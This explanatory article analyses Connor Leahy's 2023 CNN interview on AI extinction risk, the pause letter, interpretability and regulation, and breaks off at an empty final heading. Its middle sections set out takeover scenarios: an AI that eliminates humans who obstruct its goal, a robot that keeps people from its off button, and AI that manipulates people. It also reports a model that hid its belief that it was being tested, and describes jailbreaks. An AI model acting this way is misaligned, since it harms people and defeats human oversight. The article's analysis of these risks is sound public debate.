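# Connor Leahy's May 2023 CNN interview with Christiane Amanpour on AI extinction risk

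## The broadcast of 2 May 2023 and what led to it

On 2 May 2023, Connor Leahy, chief executive of the London AI company Conjecture, told the CNN anchor Christiane Amanpour that he thought human extinction from artificial intelligence was "quite likely", according to the PBS transcript (2023). He was the first guest that day on her interview programme, which runs on CNN International and the American public television network PBS. The day before, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, had made headlines by leaving Google to talk about the technology's dangers. A few weeks earlier, more than a thousand researchers and business people, including Leahy, had signed an open letter asking AI companies to halt their most ambitious training projects for at least six months. Amanpour asked Leahy about both events.

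Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence, which Leahy called "god-like" on air, is AI far more capable than humans at every kind of task. Alignment, which Amanpour called "moral alignment", is the problem of making a very capable AI do what its makers, or humanity, intend. Journalists did not use these words consistently that spring. The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* gave ChatGPT as an example of AGI, a much weaker sense of the term than Leahy meant.

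### Leahy before the interview

Leahy came to the subject by building language models, the programs behind tools like ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of it. In 2019 he built a system in his dormitory room to train a model similar to GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI was then withholding. The next year he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. *When hackers take on AI*, an episode of the podcast Deep Dive: AI with Leahy as guest, calls EleutherAI a "grassroots collective". Its members gathered on the chat platform Discord and set out to make an open copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's next and much larger model. In June 2021 they released GPT-J-6B, then the largest open-source model of the GPT-3 type, and in February 2022 they released a bigger one, GPT-NeoX-20B.

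Leahy complained to Amanpour that anyone with enough money could do cutting-edge AI work and release it on the internet. He had helped release language models online himself, though they were far smaller than the leading companies' models. That work gave him first-hand knowledge of how people make such models, which he spent a good part of the interview explaining.

Conjecture announced itself in April 2022 as an alignment research start-up (Conjecture, 2022). Leahy founded it with Black and Gabriel Alfour and ran it until 2026. The founders kept complete control and made it a for-profit company with products to sell, because they thought this would let them raise money quickly and still leave them free to expand their research. Its backers included Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried, and it raised about $10 million from venture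 capitalists.

The founders planned to train and study up-to-date models without advancing what AI could do. Part of the plan was interpretability, which means working out what goes on inside a trained model. As an example, they described finding where a model stores a particular fact and then editing it. On the more theoretical side, they proposed thinking of a language model as a simulator of many kinds of text rather than an agent with goals. They kept their results private by default because they worried that some findings could do harm if they spread. They also expected AGI to come soon, from machine-learning methods already in use.

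The alarm Leahy expressed on CNN predated that week's headlines. He had built a company around the problem a year earlier. Viewers might have counted that as expertise or as a commercial interest in the alarm, but they had little chance to weigh it, because Leahy never said what the company did. Amanpour asked him twice, each time together with another question, and he answered only the other question.

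### The pause letter

The letter Amanpour raised was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found. The institute dates the letter 22 March. The press began covering it on 29 March, about two weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-4, then its newest model.

The letter's central request was for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. Training is the long computation that produces a model. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key company, and if the companies would not agree to it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance.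 Alongside the pause, the signatories wanted developers and policymakers to work together on new regulators for AI, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

The open letter asked for a narrower pause than its reputation suggests. It states that the signatories do not mean "a pause on AI development in general". Two days after the first press reports, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) repeated the point, saying that research could continue, as could the use of systems already on the market. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) pointed out that the letter does not define how "powerful" a model is or explain how anyone would verify that a company had stopped.

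The first signatories included Musk, Wozniak, Leahy, Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque, whose company made image-generation software, and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. The institute's page later showed 31,810 signatures. In Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, the technology journalist Casey Newton noted that some of the people the institute first listed had not signed. He also cited a *Forbes* report that the institute's money came mainly from Musk, who had AI ambitions of his own.

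Within hours, critics objected for opposing reasons, and Kahn quotes three of them. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and company founder, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He argued that AI was already helping in education, health care and food, and that only governments could enforce a halt, which would mean letting them stop technologies they did not understand. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought the letter added to the hype about AI's power. They were concerned about harm AI was already doing, such as discrimination, fraud and disinformation. Narayanan also suspected that the letter would end up benefiting the companies it was supposed to regulate.

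Those companies mostly stayed away from the letter. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had made no comment when the first reports appeared. A spokesperson for Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, said only that the debate was helpful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). On air, Amanpour wrongly described the signatories as "big AI and tech giants" and spoke of a call for a pause by "the big giants of this". Some of the signatories were famous, but they were trying to stop the companies with the largest models. Leahy did not correct her or mention that he had signed the letter.

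By 2 May the six-month pause would have been barely six weeks old, but Amanpour already took it for granted that the call for it had failed. Neither of her guests disputed that. Reuters had reported on 1 May that a committee of EU lawmakers had agreed on new proposals for the AI Act, the EU's planned law on AI, under which companies would have to disclose the copyrighted material they train on. But the Act was in preparation long before the letter, and a copyright disclosure rule falls far short of a halt in training. The letter's more plausible achievement by then was publicity. Newton had called it a milestone in bringing "existential AI dread" to mainstream awareness, and its argument had persuaded him despite his doubts about Musk.

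### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton was 75 and had worked at Google for a decade. Journalists call him the "godfather of AI" because of his research on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples and underlie ChatGPT and its rivals. On Monday 1 May the *New York Times* reported that he had resigned and now regretted his work. He denied on Twitter that he had left to criticise Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly". He told the BBC that his age was also a reason for leaving.

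In the same interview Hinton said that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, as far as he could tell, but that they soon might be. One reason he gave was that many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it instantly, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned. On Tuesday, the day of Leahy's interview, Hinton spoke to another CNN anchor, Jake Tapper. CNN reporter Jennifer Korn quotes him in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’* as calling himself "just a scientist who suddenly realized that these things are getting smarter than us".

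These worries were not new, but they were probably harder to dismiss coming from Hinton than they had been in March. A sceptic could treat the pause letter as Musk's project, and even Newton, who agreed with it, wrote that he applied "a pretty steep discount" to anything Musk said. Hinton had helped to invent the technology and had just left one of the leading AI companies, though partly to retire because of his age. Leahy drew on Hinton's standing in his second answer, calling him "the closest we have to Einstein in the field of A.I."

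Hinton's public statements that week were mostly about losing control of AI, which is a broader worry than extinction. In the BBC clip that Amanpour played, he asks how to reduce the long-term risk of "things more intelligent than us taking control". Amanpour introduced the subject of human extinction, telling Leahy that Hinton thought it "not inconceivable". This was fair, since Hinton told Reuters the day after the broadcast that he was "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. Leahy went much further than "not inconceivable", calling extinction "quite likely" in his first full sentence on the subject.

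Leahy and Hinton disagreed more about what to do. Amanpour told viewers that Hinton "may have been one of" the signatories of the pause letter, and Leahy again did not correct her. Hinton had not signed, as Fortune (2023) had reported on 1 May and he confirmed to Tapper on the day of the broadcast. "I don't think we can stop the progress," he told Tapper, because if people in America stopped, people in China would not. He had also told the BBC that he did not think development should stop, since in the shorter term he expected far more benefit than risk from AI. *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) reports that later that week he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and then tweeted that his own position was to continue developing AI and put "comparable resources into making sure it's safe".

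Hinton told Tapper that he had not signed "the petition saying we should stop working on AI", which overstated what the letter asked for. His point about China still applies to the narrower request, because a halt in American training runs alone would also have given Chinese laboratories time to catch up. Leahy thought the letter too weak, and told Amanpour that he personally pushed for a moratorium longer than six months. He and Hinton agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. At the end of May, Hinton did sign a joint warning, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, which does not call for a pause.

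### The programme

PBS and the New York public station WNET launched *Amanpour and Company* with CNN in September 2018 as a series of long interviews. PBS lists the 2 May edition, *Connor Leahy and Marietje Schaake; Yo-Yo Ma; Ben Smith* (2023), at 55 minutes and 38 seconds, and AI was the first of its three subjects.

Amanpour opened with Hinton's departure and the BBC clip, then turned to business news. Samsung had that day banned its staff from using tools like ChatGPT, citing security concerns, and IBM planned to pause hiring for roles that AI might fill, which by her account put nearly 8,000 jobs at risk over five years. Neither story has much to do with extinction, and her questions also ranged beyond it. She asked Leahy, who was with her in the London studio, first about the end of the human race, then about the pause letter, how engineers could fail to understand their own machines,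 whether AI might end wars or hunger, the IBM jobs, and finally regulation.

The published transcript gets a crucial word wrong. In it, Amanpour asks whether AI could lead to the "extension of the human race", but she evidently said "extinction". The PBS captions have that word, she had used it a moment earlier in her introduction, and Leahy's "unfortunately" makes no sense otherwise. Elsewhere the captions are less reliable than the transcript; for example, they leave out Leahy's remark about wanting a longer pause.

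Amanpour next interviewed Marietje Schaake, who joined by video link from Stanford University, to discuss regulation in more depth. Schaake was international policy director at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center and a former member of the European Parliament. She had heard Leahy's interview and disagreed with parts of it, but the two did not speak to each other on air. Between Schaake's answers, Amanpour played a clip of Wozniak, who had talked about spam and stolen passwords on CNN that morning. Amanpour ended the discussion with a remark by Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb, that scientists who see something "technically sweet" do it first and argue about it afterwards.

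The cellist Yo-Yo Ma followed and talked about playing music in national parks and other landscapes. Amanpour asked him too whether the threat of AI had come to his attention. The last guest was Ben Smith, the founding editor of *BuzzFeed News*. CNN also put the Leahy interview online as a separate clip, with his phrase "god-like AI" in the title. Public television showed the whole programme again that summer. GPB's *Connor Leahy and Marietje Schaake; Yo-Yo Ma; Ben Smith* (2023), a listing from Georgia's public broadcaster, dates the repeat to 23 August.

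## Why Leahy called extinction likely

Leahy never laid out his case in one piece on air. It came out in fragments, between Amanpour's questions about the pause letter, jobs and world peace. Put in order, the fragments in the PBS transcript make this argument:

1. The leading AI companies are trying to build systems that outdo humans at everything.
2. Engineers do not write such systems line by line. They "grow" them.
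3. Nobody understands how the systems work inside or knows how to control them.
4. Far more money and talent go into making AI capable than into alignment.
5. So if someone builds a system vastly more intelligent than the human race, it will probably end badly for us.

He also thought the danger was close enough to "probably affect you and me and definitely our children".

Leahy attached a condition to "quite likely" that viewers could easily miss. He told Amanpour that things would not end well "if we continue at this pace". He stated the condition more firmly in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), a long podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg released on 22 June. There he said it was "game over" if nothing changed, but that people could still change course.

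### Milk bacteria and a box of knobs

Amanpour could not see how people could build a machine without knowing how it worked. Leahy first compared it to breeding bacteria that make better milk (he may have meant yoghurt, since bacteria don't make milk). A breeder can try many bacteria, keep the best, breed from them and repeat, without knowing what their genes do. Leahy then asked her to picture an AI program as a box with billions of knobs. A supercomputer turns the knobs until it finds a setting that works, and nobody can say what the knobs mean.

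What engineers actually do is more methodical. They design a neural network and fill it with random numbers, called weights. To train a language model, they have it read a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next word. A score called the loss, $L$, is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that really came next. The computer then calculates, for each weight $w$, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and moves it a small step in the better direction:

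$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The method is called gradient descent.

Leahy was right on the main point, that people choose the design, the data and the score, but nobody writes the program's behaviour, which comes out of the process. OpenAI (2015) drew the same contrast in its launch announcement, explaining that developers no longer "hand-code a new algorithm for each problem". The bacteria comparison also illustrates a difficulty that matters for his argument, which is that training scores only what the model puts out and so can bring other traits along, as happens when a breeder selects cows for milk.

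But both comparisons make training sound less directed than it is. Breeders choose among many organisms that differ by chance, whereas gradient descent adjusts one network and calculates which way to move every weight. Bacteria also evolved to survive and reproduce long before anyone bred them. An untrained network has no such history, so the comparison might have led a viewer to think that AI has a survival instinct, which Leahy's argument does not need. He did warn Amanpour that the comparison was inexact.

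The knobs are closer to the truth, since weights are numbers that a computer adjusts. The box is misleading, because researchers who have a model can read every weight, change any of them and watch each step of the calculation, but they have trouble working out what the weights and steps mean.

### What the companies said they were building

Leahy said that Google, OpenAI and others were explicitly trying to build "god-like intelligence", and that this was in their founding documents. That goal isn't in those documents, at least not in those terms. OpenAI's 2015 announcement included a forecast for the whole field, that AI would "in the extreme case" reach human performance on "virtually every intellectual task". Its later charter went further, defining AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but this is still well short of what Leahy meant by "god-like".

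DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, also aimed for general intelligence from the start. Its founders wanted to create "artificial agents with general intelligence", according to co-founder Legg in *From academia to industry*. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, said at a Google event that its mission was to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else", IBTimes UK reported. Less than two weeks before the broadcast, when Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Hassabis told his staff they would be building "ever more capable and general AI", according to Google DeepMind (2023).

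Leahy was therefore wrong about the founding documents but had a good sense of where the companies were heading. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) confirmed this on 22 May, less than three weeks after the interview. In it, Sam Altman and two of his co-founders discussed systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" and acknowledged "the possibility of existential risk". They were building the technology anyway because they expected it to lead to a much better world and thought that trying to stop it would be difficult and risky.

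### Are the systems black boxes?

On CNN, Leahy called AI systems "complete black boxes" and said "we have no idea" how they work internally. When he repeated the second claim on the podcast, Greenberg suggested that it was an exaggeration. Leahy agreed that it was "a bit of an exaggeration" and offered "basically no idea" instead. He meant that he could not explain why GPT had given a particular answer or fix the thought that led to it. His own company had set out to research these problems, so he knew that the systems were not completely opaque.

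Researchers can now see much more of what happens inside these models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that trains one copy of a model to describe in words the numbers passing through the network, and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from that description. If the second copy succeeds, the description must carry information about the numbers. Anthropic used the tool to check its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

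A full explanation of how a model works has been harder to get. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to have this as its main goal, has turned to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One of its aims is to improve and deploy tools that monitor a model's internal activity directly, which are increasingly needed because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that Google DeepMind's team had already given up on "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier.

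Cammarata is less pessimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons, the small units that make up a network, even in very large models. He and his colleagues could once interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image-recognition model. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, they could easily interpret at least 99% of them. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is far from enough to predict what a whole model will do in a new situation.

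Calling AI models "complete black boxes" was too strong in 2023 and is plainly wrong now, but Leahy's argument needs only the narrower claim that nobody can yet look inside a powerful model and certify that it is safe. OpenAI's leaders conceded as much in May 2023, when they called making a superintelligence safe "an open research question". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still expected the unplanned behaviours of AI to become "increasingly difficult to predict".

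### Fewer than 200 people

Amanpour raised the gap between spending on capability and spending on safety, and Leahy agreed that it was "completely unsustainable". He contrasted the billions of dollars and "thousands, tens of thousands" of engineers and scientists working on capability with the number of people working full-time on alignment, which was "probably less than 200 people, if I had to guess". He gave no source for that figure, which depends heavily on who is counted. His estimate excluded the wider field of AI safety, which he described as only a bit larger.

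His point does not depend on the exact number, though. With 10,000 people building more capable systems, 200 alignment researchers would be one for every 50. If he had undercounted and there were 600, there would still be one for every 17.

A more serious objection is that safety and capability work are hard to separate. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* called safety versus capability a "false dichotomy" and said that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If so, a count of alignment specialists leaves out some useful safety work. OpenAI had an interest in saying this, just as Leahy, who ran an alignment company, had an interest in saying that alignment needed more money. But OpenAI also admitted there that it would need new alignment techniques as its models became more powerful, so the number of people working on alignment matters however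 they are counted.

### How close the danger was

Leahy gave Amanpour no date. He pointed out that Hinton no longer believed the danger was decades away. He was more specific with Greenberg, saying he expected each two-year period to bring at least as much progress as the one before.

Later evidence has supported that forecast. The evaluation organisation METR tests models on a large set of tasks and scores each task's difficulty by how long people took to do it. In its original results, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. For METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added far longer tasks and found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*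 (2026).

Leahy's "god-like" system does not exist yet, and the same models are weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Superintelligence might not be far off if AI speeds up its own development. METR studied this at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to a summary by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October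 2026* (2026). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that simply extending the trend would bring superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

All of this supports Leahy on timing, but fast progress is not evidence that AI will cause extinction. In June 2023 he saw three possibilities for "the next couple of years": AI agents would become so powerful that everyone died, progress would slow down or governments would take control, or companies would build systems that mostly did as they were told but whose safeguards broke easily. Three and a half years later, the third looks closest to what happened.

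### How would it happen?

Early in the interview, Amanpour asked Leahy how AI could wipe out humanity. He answered that companies were trying to build god-like intelligence. When she asked what "god-like" meant, he explained the term and added that he did not expect such a system "to end well". Amanpour then moved on to the pause letter, and neither of them returned to her first question, so viewers never heard how a very intelligent program would kill anyone.

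Leahy may have left this out on purpose. He told Greenberg that he disliked giving scenarios because critics would find one detail that didn't work and then dismiss the whole risk. He called this "futurist whack-a-mole". The worry is reasonable in a debate among specialists, but on television the omission meant that viewers new to the subject had to accept the most important step in his argument on trust.

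Leahy explained to Greenberg that a system will do better at whatever goal it has with more resources and nobody interfering. A sufficiently capable system therefore has a reason to take what people need and to stop them from getting in its way, even if it isn't hostile to them. Leahy imagined an AI whose goal is to build huge obelisks. It starts digging up mountains for the stone, and humans object. Since humans have nuclear weapons and might use them on the obelisks, the AI gets rid of the humans, much as people building a dam will flood an ant colony in the valley.

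Leahy's older answer to the objection that someone could just switch the AI off was the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot has no will to live, but it stops people from reaching its off button because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. By 2023 he preferred a simpler answer, that nobody would press the button. Companies' share prices depended on deploying AI as widely as possible, and hobbyists were running open-source models on their own computers.

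Leahy was vaguer about how a program would become powerful enough to defeat everyone. He asked Greenberg to imagine a thousand copies of the mathematician John von Neumann that never sleep, feel no pity and have orders to make as much money as possible. They might steal, hack and blackmail. Greenberg objected that there was "still a big gap between that and the end of the world". Greenberg himself later suggested that the copies could make a billion dollars, use it to run another 100,000 copies of themselves, and then build an army of drones. Leahy liked this scenario but would not commit to it. He compared the problem to playing a chess champion, where he could predict who would win but not the moves.

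Each step in Greenberg's chain is plausible, but the whole chain can still be unlikely. Five steps with an 80% chance each have about a 33% chance of all happening. Leahy's chess comparison partly answers this, because it suggests that many routes lead to the same result, so blocking one would not be enough. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described a slower route in an interview that Fortune (2023) reported the day after the CNN broadcast. He thought society might come to depend on AI so completely that it would be helpless if the AI stopped serving its makers' interests.

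### The case against

Leahy's mechanism depends on an advanced AI pursuing a goal without limit. Greenberg pointed out that people don't do this, since they want many things at once, and even someone who badly wants to be rich will not usually end all life on Earth for it. Leahy replied that people get tired and settle, while developers build AI to get the highest score it can. He expected it to behave more like speedrunners, who spend years finding ways to finish a video game a little faster. When Greenberg said that an Olympic athlete would not destroy the world for a medal, Leahy answered that the athlete would happily trample an ants' nest for one.

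This reply depends on the assumption that AI will care as little about people as athletes do about ants. Leahy accepted that developers might be able to build an AI that disliked killing, but said they did not know how. His evidence was that ChatGPT seemed helpful and polite until someone entered a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around its rules. Jailbreaks show that good behaviour can be fragile, but not that the AI is secretly pursuing a single goal. Unless something like that is true, it is hard to get from "we cannot guarantee control" to "extinction is quite likely".

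Aidan Gomez rejected this line of argument. He had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and ran Cohere, an AI company in which Hinton was an investor. In an Associated Press story that Fortune carried the day after Leahy's interview, he said such warnings relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning". He thought talk of models somehow getting access to nuclear weapons was unproductive and harmful to people working on practical policy.

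Hinton addressed the point about access at a conference that same day. He said that AI systems would have learned from everything people had written about manipulation, so even if they could not pull levers themselves, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". Gomez was talking about the models of the time, which Leahy agreed were not dangerous enough to end the world. Leahy told Greenberg that even AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 set its own sub-goals and search the web, was too primitive, although he expected the world to end through something like it. He and Gomez disagreed about what later models would be able to do. The evidence since 2023 favours Leahy on that question, but it has not settled whether such models would turn on people.

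In the same story, Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, was angry that Hinton was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography to worry about "something farther off". She did not argue that extinction was impossible. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter and largely shared Hinton's concerns, took both kinds of danger seriously but did not think simply saying "We're doomed" would help.

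Greenberg gave Leahy the layman's version of the doubt, which is that people are always predicting the end of the world and it has never come. Leahy said that this was no way to judge a technology, since a turkey has excellent evidence that the farmer is its friend until Thanksgiving. He thought anyone who expected progress to stop had the burden of proof. That is fair to ask of people who doubt that superintelligence is coming. But someone can expect superintelligence and still doubt that it will kill everyone, and on that question Leahy had as much to prove as his critics.

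## What should be done: Leahy, Schaake and the July panel

Near the end of the interview, Amanpour asked Leahy whether anyone could put the genie back. According to the PBS transcript, he said he didn't know but had several requests for governments.

Leahy first told Amanpour that heads of AI laboratories had spoken openly about extinction risk as far back as 2011, but that the public had not heard about it. He wanted Parliament and Congress to call them to testify under oath about how dangerous they thought their systems were and what could be done, and he thought sensible regulation had to start there. He also wanted a longer pause in training than the six months in the open letter. His most ambitious request came after Amanpour mentioned CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva run jointly by a group of mostly European governments. He said he would "absolutely love" to see governments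 jointly control AI research, and AGI research in particular. He didn't object to the many small uses of AI, which he thought posed no significant risk.

CERN is an odd model for a shared AI laboratory. Its founding convention requires it to publish its results, whereas Amanpour described it as a sort of island where scientists keep their work from the public until it is ready. CERN also can't stop anyone else from doing particle physics. A shared AI laboratory would likewise leave Google and OpenAI free to continue their own work, unless governments banned private companies from building superintelligence and could catch those who tried. Leahy's proposal depends on that ban, and he didn't explain how it would work.

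When Amanpour asked why the call for a pause had gone nowhere, Leahy blamed a lack of information. People in his field often told him that the public didn't care, but he thought they were wrong. He had a point. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But this concern has not put much pressure on governments. In June 2025 surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, also tested messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most. Telling people about extinction may therefore be a poor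 way to get the regulation Leahy wanted, even if they believe it.

### Schaake on company power

Schaake was more concerned with who was making the decisions now than with what a future AI might do. She said Microsoft and Google were watching each other rather than the risks to society, and were releasing poorly researched products to the public as an experiment. She found it unacceptable that they had this power and wanted elected lawmakers to take it from them.

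She disagreed with Leahy that AI was "entirely a lawless space". Discrimination is illegal whether a person or a program does it. She worried that the victims might never find out, because the companies kept the data and the workings of their systems secret. Leahy had called AI a black box because scientists did not understand it. Part of the problem Schaake described is much easier to solve, because a government could end the companies' secrecy by ordering them to let inspectors in.

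The EU was already finishing a law along these lines. Schaake explained that the AI Act would regulate AI according to how people used it, with stricter duties where the risk to someone's rights or livelihood was greater. Her examples included programs that screen job applicants' CVs or decide who gets into college. She was much gloomier about the United States, which had long trusted markets and still had no federal data protection law, even though companies need huge amounts of data to train AI.

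Schaake also did not trust companies to regulate themselves. Amanpour cited AI-generated videos in which fake news anchors praised Venezuela's economy. YouTube took the videos down, and the company whose software had produced them promised to ban such uses. Schaake replied that many other companies offered similar tools. She objected to letting companies decide what counted as a bad use, which she considered a political question.

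This was also behind her objection to "god-like". She said AI's abilities did not "fall from the heavens", because people designed, tested and improved them every day. She found it troubling that many of those people had noticed the danger only after pushing the technology forward. Her criticism holds even if Leahy was right that engineers "grow" AI without understanding it, because people who choose to grow something dangerous are still responsible for it.

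Leahy and Schaake also agreed on several points. Schaake called it "preposterous" that companies kept playing with a risk that their own experts described as the end of human civilisation. She wanted public leaders to ask what those experts knew and how to find out, which is close to Leahy's request for testimony. She thought open letters and resignations were not enough and wanted the experts to change what they did. Both thought that a few people in technology companies should not make such decisions, and Leahy included himself among those people.

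From Leahy's point of view, the law Schaake described had a large gap. Rules about CV screening matter only once an employer uses a system, but he feared that a sufficiently capable system would be dangerous before anyone had found a use for it. Schaake did not say how a law based on uses would deal with that.

### The panel of 27 July

Twelve weeks later Amanpour brought Leahy back with Nina Schick, an AI adviser who had written a book on deepfakes; Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science; and Priya Lakhani, who ran the education technology company Century Tech and had advised the British government on AI. Amanpour asked each of them what kept them up at night.

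Schick answered first. She wanted to separate the "hypothetical scenario" of AI taking over from reality, which was that "we decide", according to the transcript from Amanpour and Company (2023). Leahy said he fully agreed that people had a choice, but that without a change of course he expected AI to take control. He pointed out that humans and chimpanzees have a common ancestor. One branch developed brains about three times as large, went to the moon and built nuclear weapons, and the other is now completely at its mercy. (He put the split a couple of million years ago, but most estimates are six million or more.)

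The comparison with chimpanzees shows how much power intelligence can bring, and it holds even if humans don't hate them. But people can design AI, train it and choose whether to create it, while chimpanzees had no such control over us. That is why Leahy could accept Schick's point without giving up his own. They differed over whether people would use that choice in time.

It was also unclear who "we" were. Schick herself later said that a few companies, some of them more powerful than most countries, could build these systems. Lakhani thought it would be a problem if four or five companies held all the power. Hall complained that "tech bros" dominated the discussions with Joe Biden and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. She wanted women, people of different ages and people from other fields to be involved in designing AI. The panel's views on this were close to Schaake's.

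Hall's most urgent concern was elections, with the United States due to vote in 2024 and Britain likely to. She wanted governments to move very fast against fake news but work out global rules for AI more slowly, as the technology developed. She compared AI to early cars, when someone had to walk in front with a lamp and nobody could have written the traffic laws needed a hundred years later. She called current AI "very dumb" and thought there was a lot of scaremongering. Her approach makes sense if AI improves slowly enough for lawmakers to learn from each generation. Leahy expected it to improve too fast for that, and progress since then has been closer to his expectations than to hers.

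Leahy took the harms she was worried about seriously. He said anyone could download a program, copy a person's voice from a 15-second sample and use it to call that person's grandparents and ask for money. Criminals were already doing this. He also told the panel that he imagined AI taking over by charming, manipulating and negotiating with people, rather than with killer robots. It would make companies billions of dollars "until the CEO is no longer needed". If he was right, the deception Hall feared in elections was an early form of the danger he feared later.

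Lakhani worried about disinformation as well, but even more about missing AI's benefits, such as finding tumours earlier where hospitals lack radiologists. She said governments had plenty of white papers and needed to act on them.

### Was a sandwich more regulated?

Leahy said that selling a sandwich to the public involved more regulation than building "potentially god-like intelligence". He said AI companies faced no oversight, audits or licensing, and that nobody could stop them from putting their work on the internet.

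The sandwich half of Leahy's comparison is easy to confirm. In England, where he was speaking, anyone opening a sandwich shop must register with the local council at least 28 days beforehand, keep written food-safety procedures and allow inspections. Since 2021, a shop that wraps its sandwiches before customers order them must also list every ingredient on the label and highlight the allergens.

The AI half was too sweeping. Data protection law applied to AI companies, as did the discrimination law that Schaake mentioned. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used data protection law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned on 28 April, four days before the broadcast. So a regulator could stop an AI company from offering a product, at least for a month in one country.

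But Leahy was talking about building superintelligence, and on that point he was right about Britain, the EU and the United States. None of them had a law requiring a company to get a licence, pass a safety test or even tell the government before training a more powerful model. Senator Lindsey Graham made a similar comparison at a Senate hearing two weeks after the interview, using nuclear power plants, which nobody can simply decide to build. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing shows that Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, opposed a new agency for AI but conceded that no existing agency regulated the technology itself.

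The EU has since filled part of the gap. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that by mid-May 2023 two parliamentary committees had approved a draft of the AI Act with new language on "foundation models", the large general-purpose models behind tools like ChatGPT. The EU adopted the Act in 2024. Since August 2025 it has required companies to notify the European Commission when they know that a model's training will pass a threshold of $10^{25}$ calculations, and to assess and reduce the serious risks of such models. These requirements still aren't the licensing Leahy had in mind.

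The largest models, which worried Leahy more, already have their own rules, but the rules that Schaake described on air have taken longer. Mia Hoffmann, a researcher at CSET, warned in May 2023 that many requirements for "high-risk" uses, which include CV screening, depended on technical standards that did not exist yet. Most of these requirements were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but the standards came late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay.

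American federal law has changed less. The government reviews powerful new models before release, but Altman confirmed in September 2026 that the process is voluntary, and the White House does not plan to publish its framework, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Leahy's comparison still largely holds at the federal level.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

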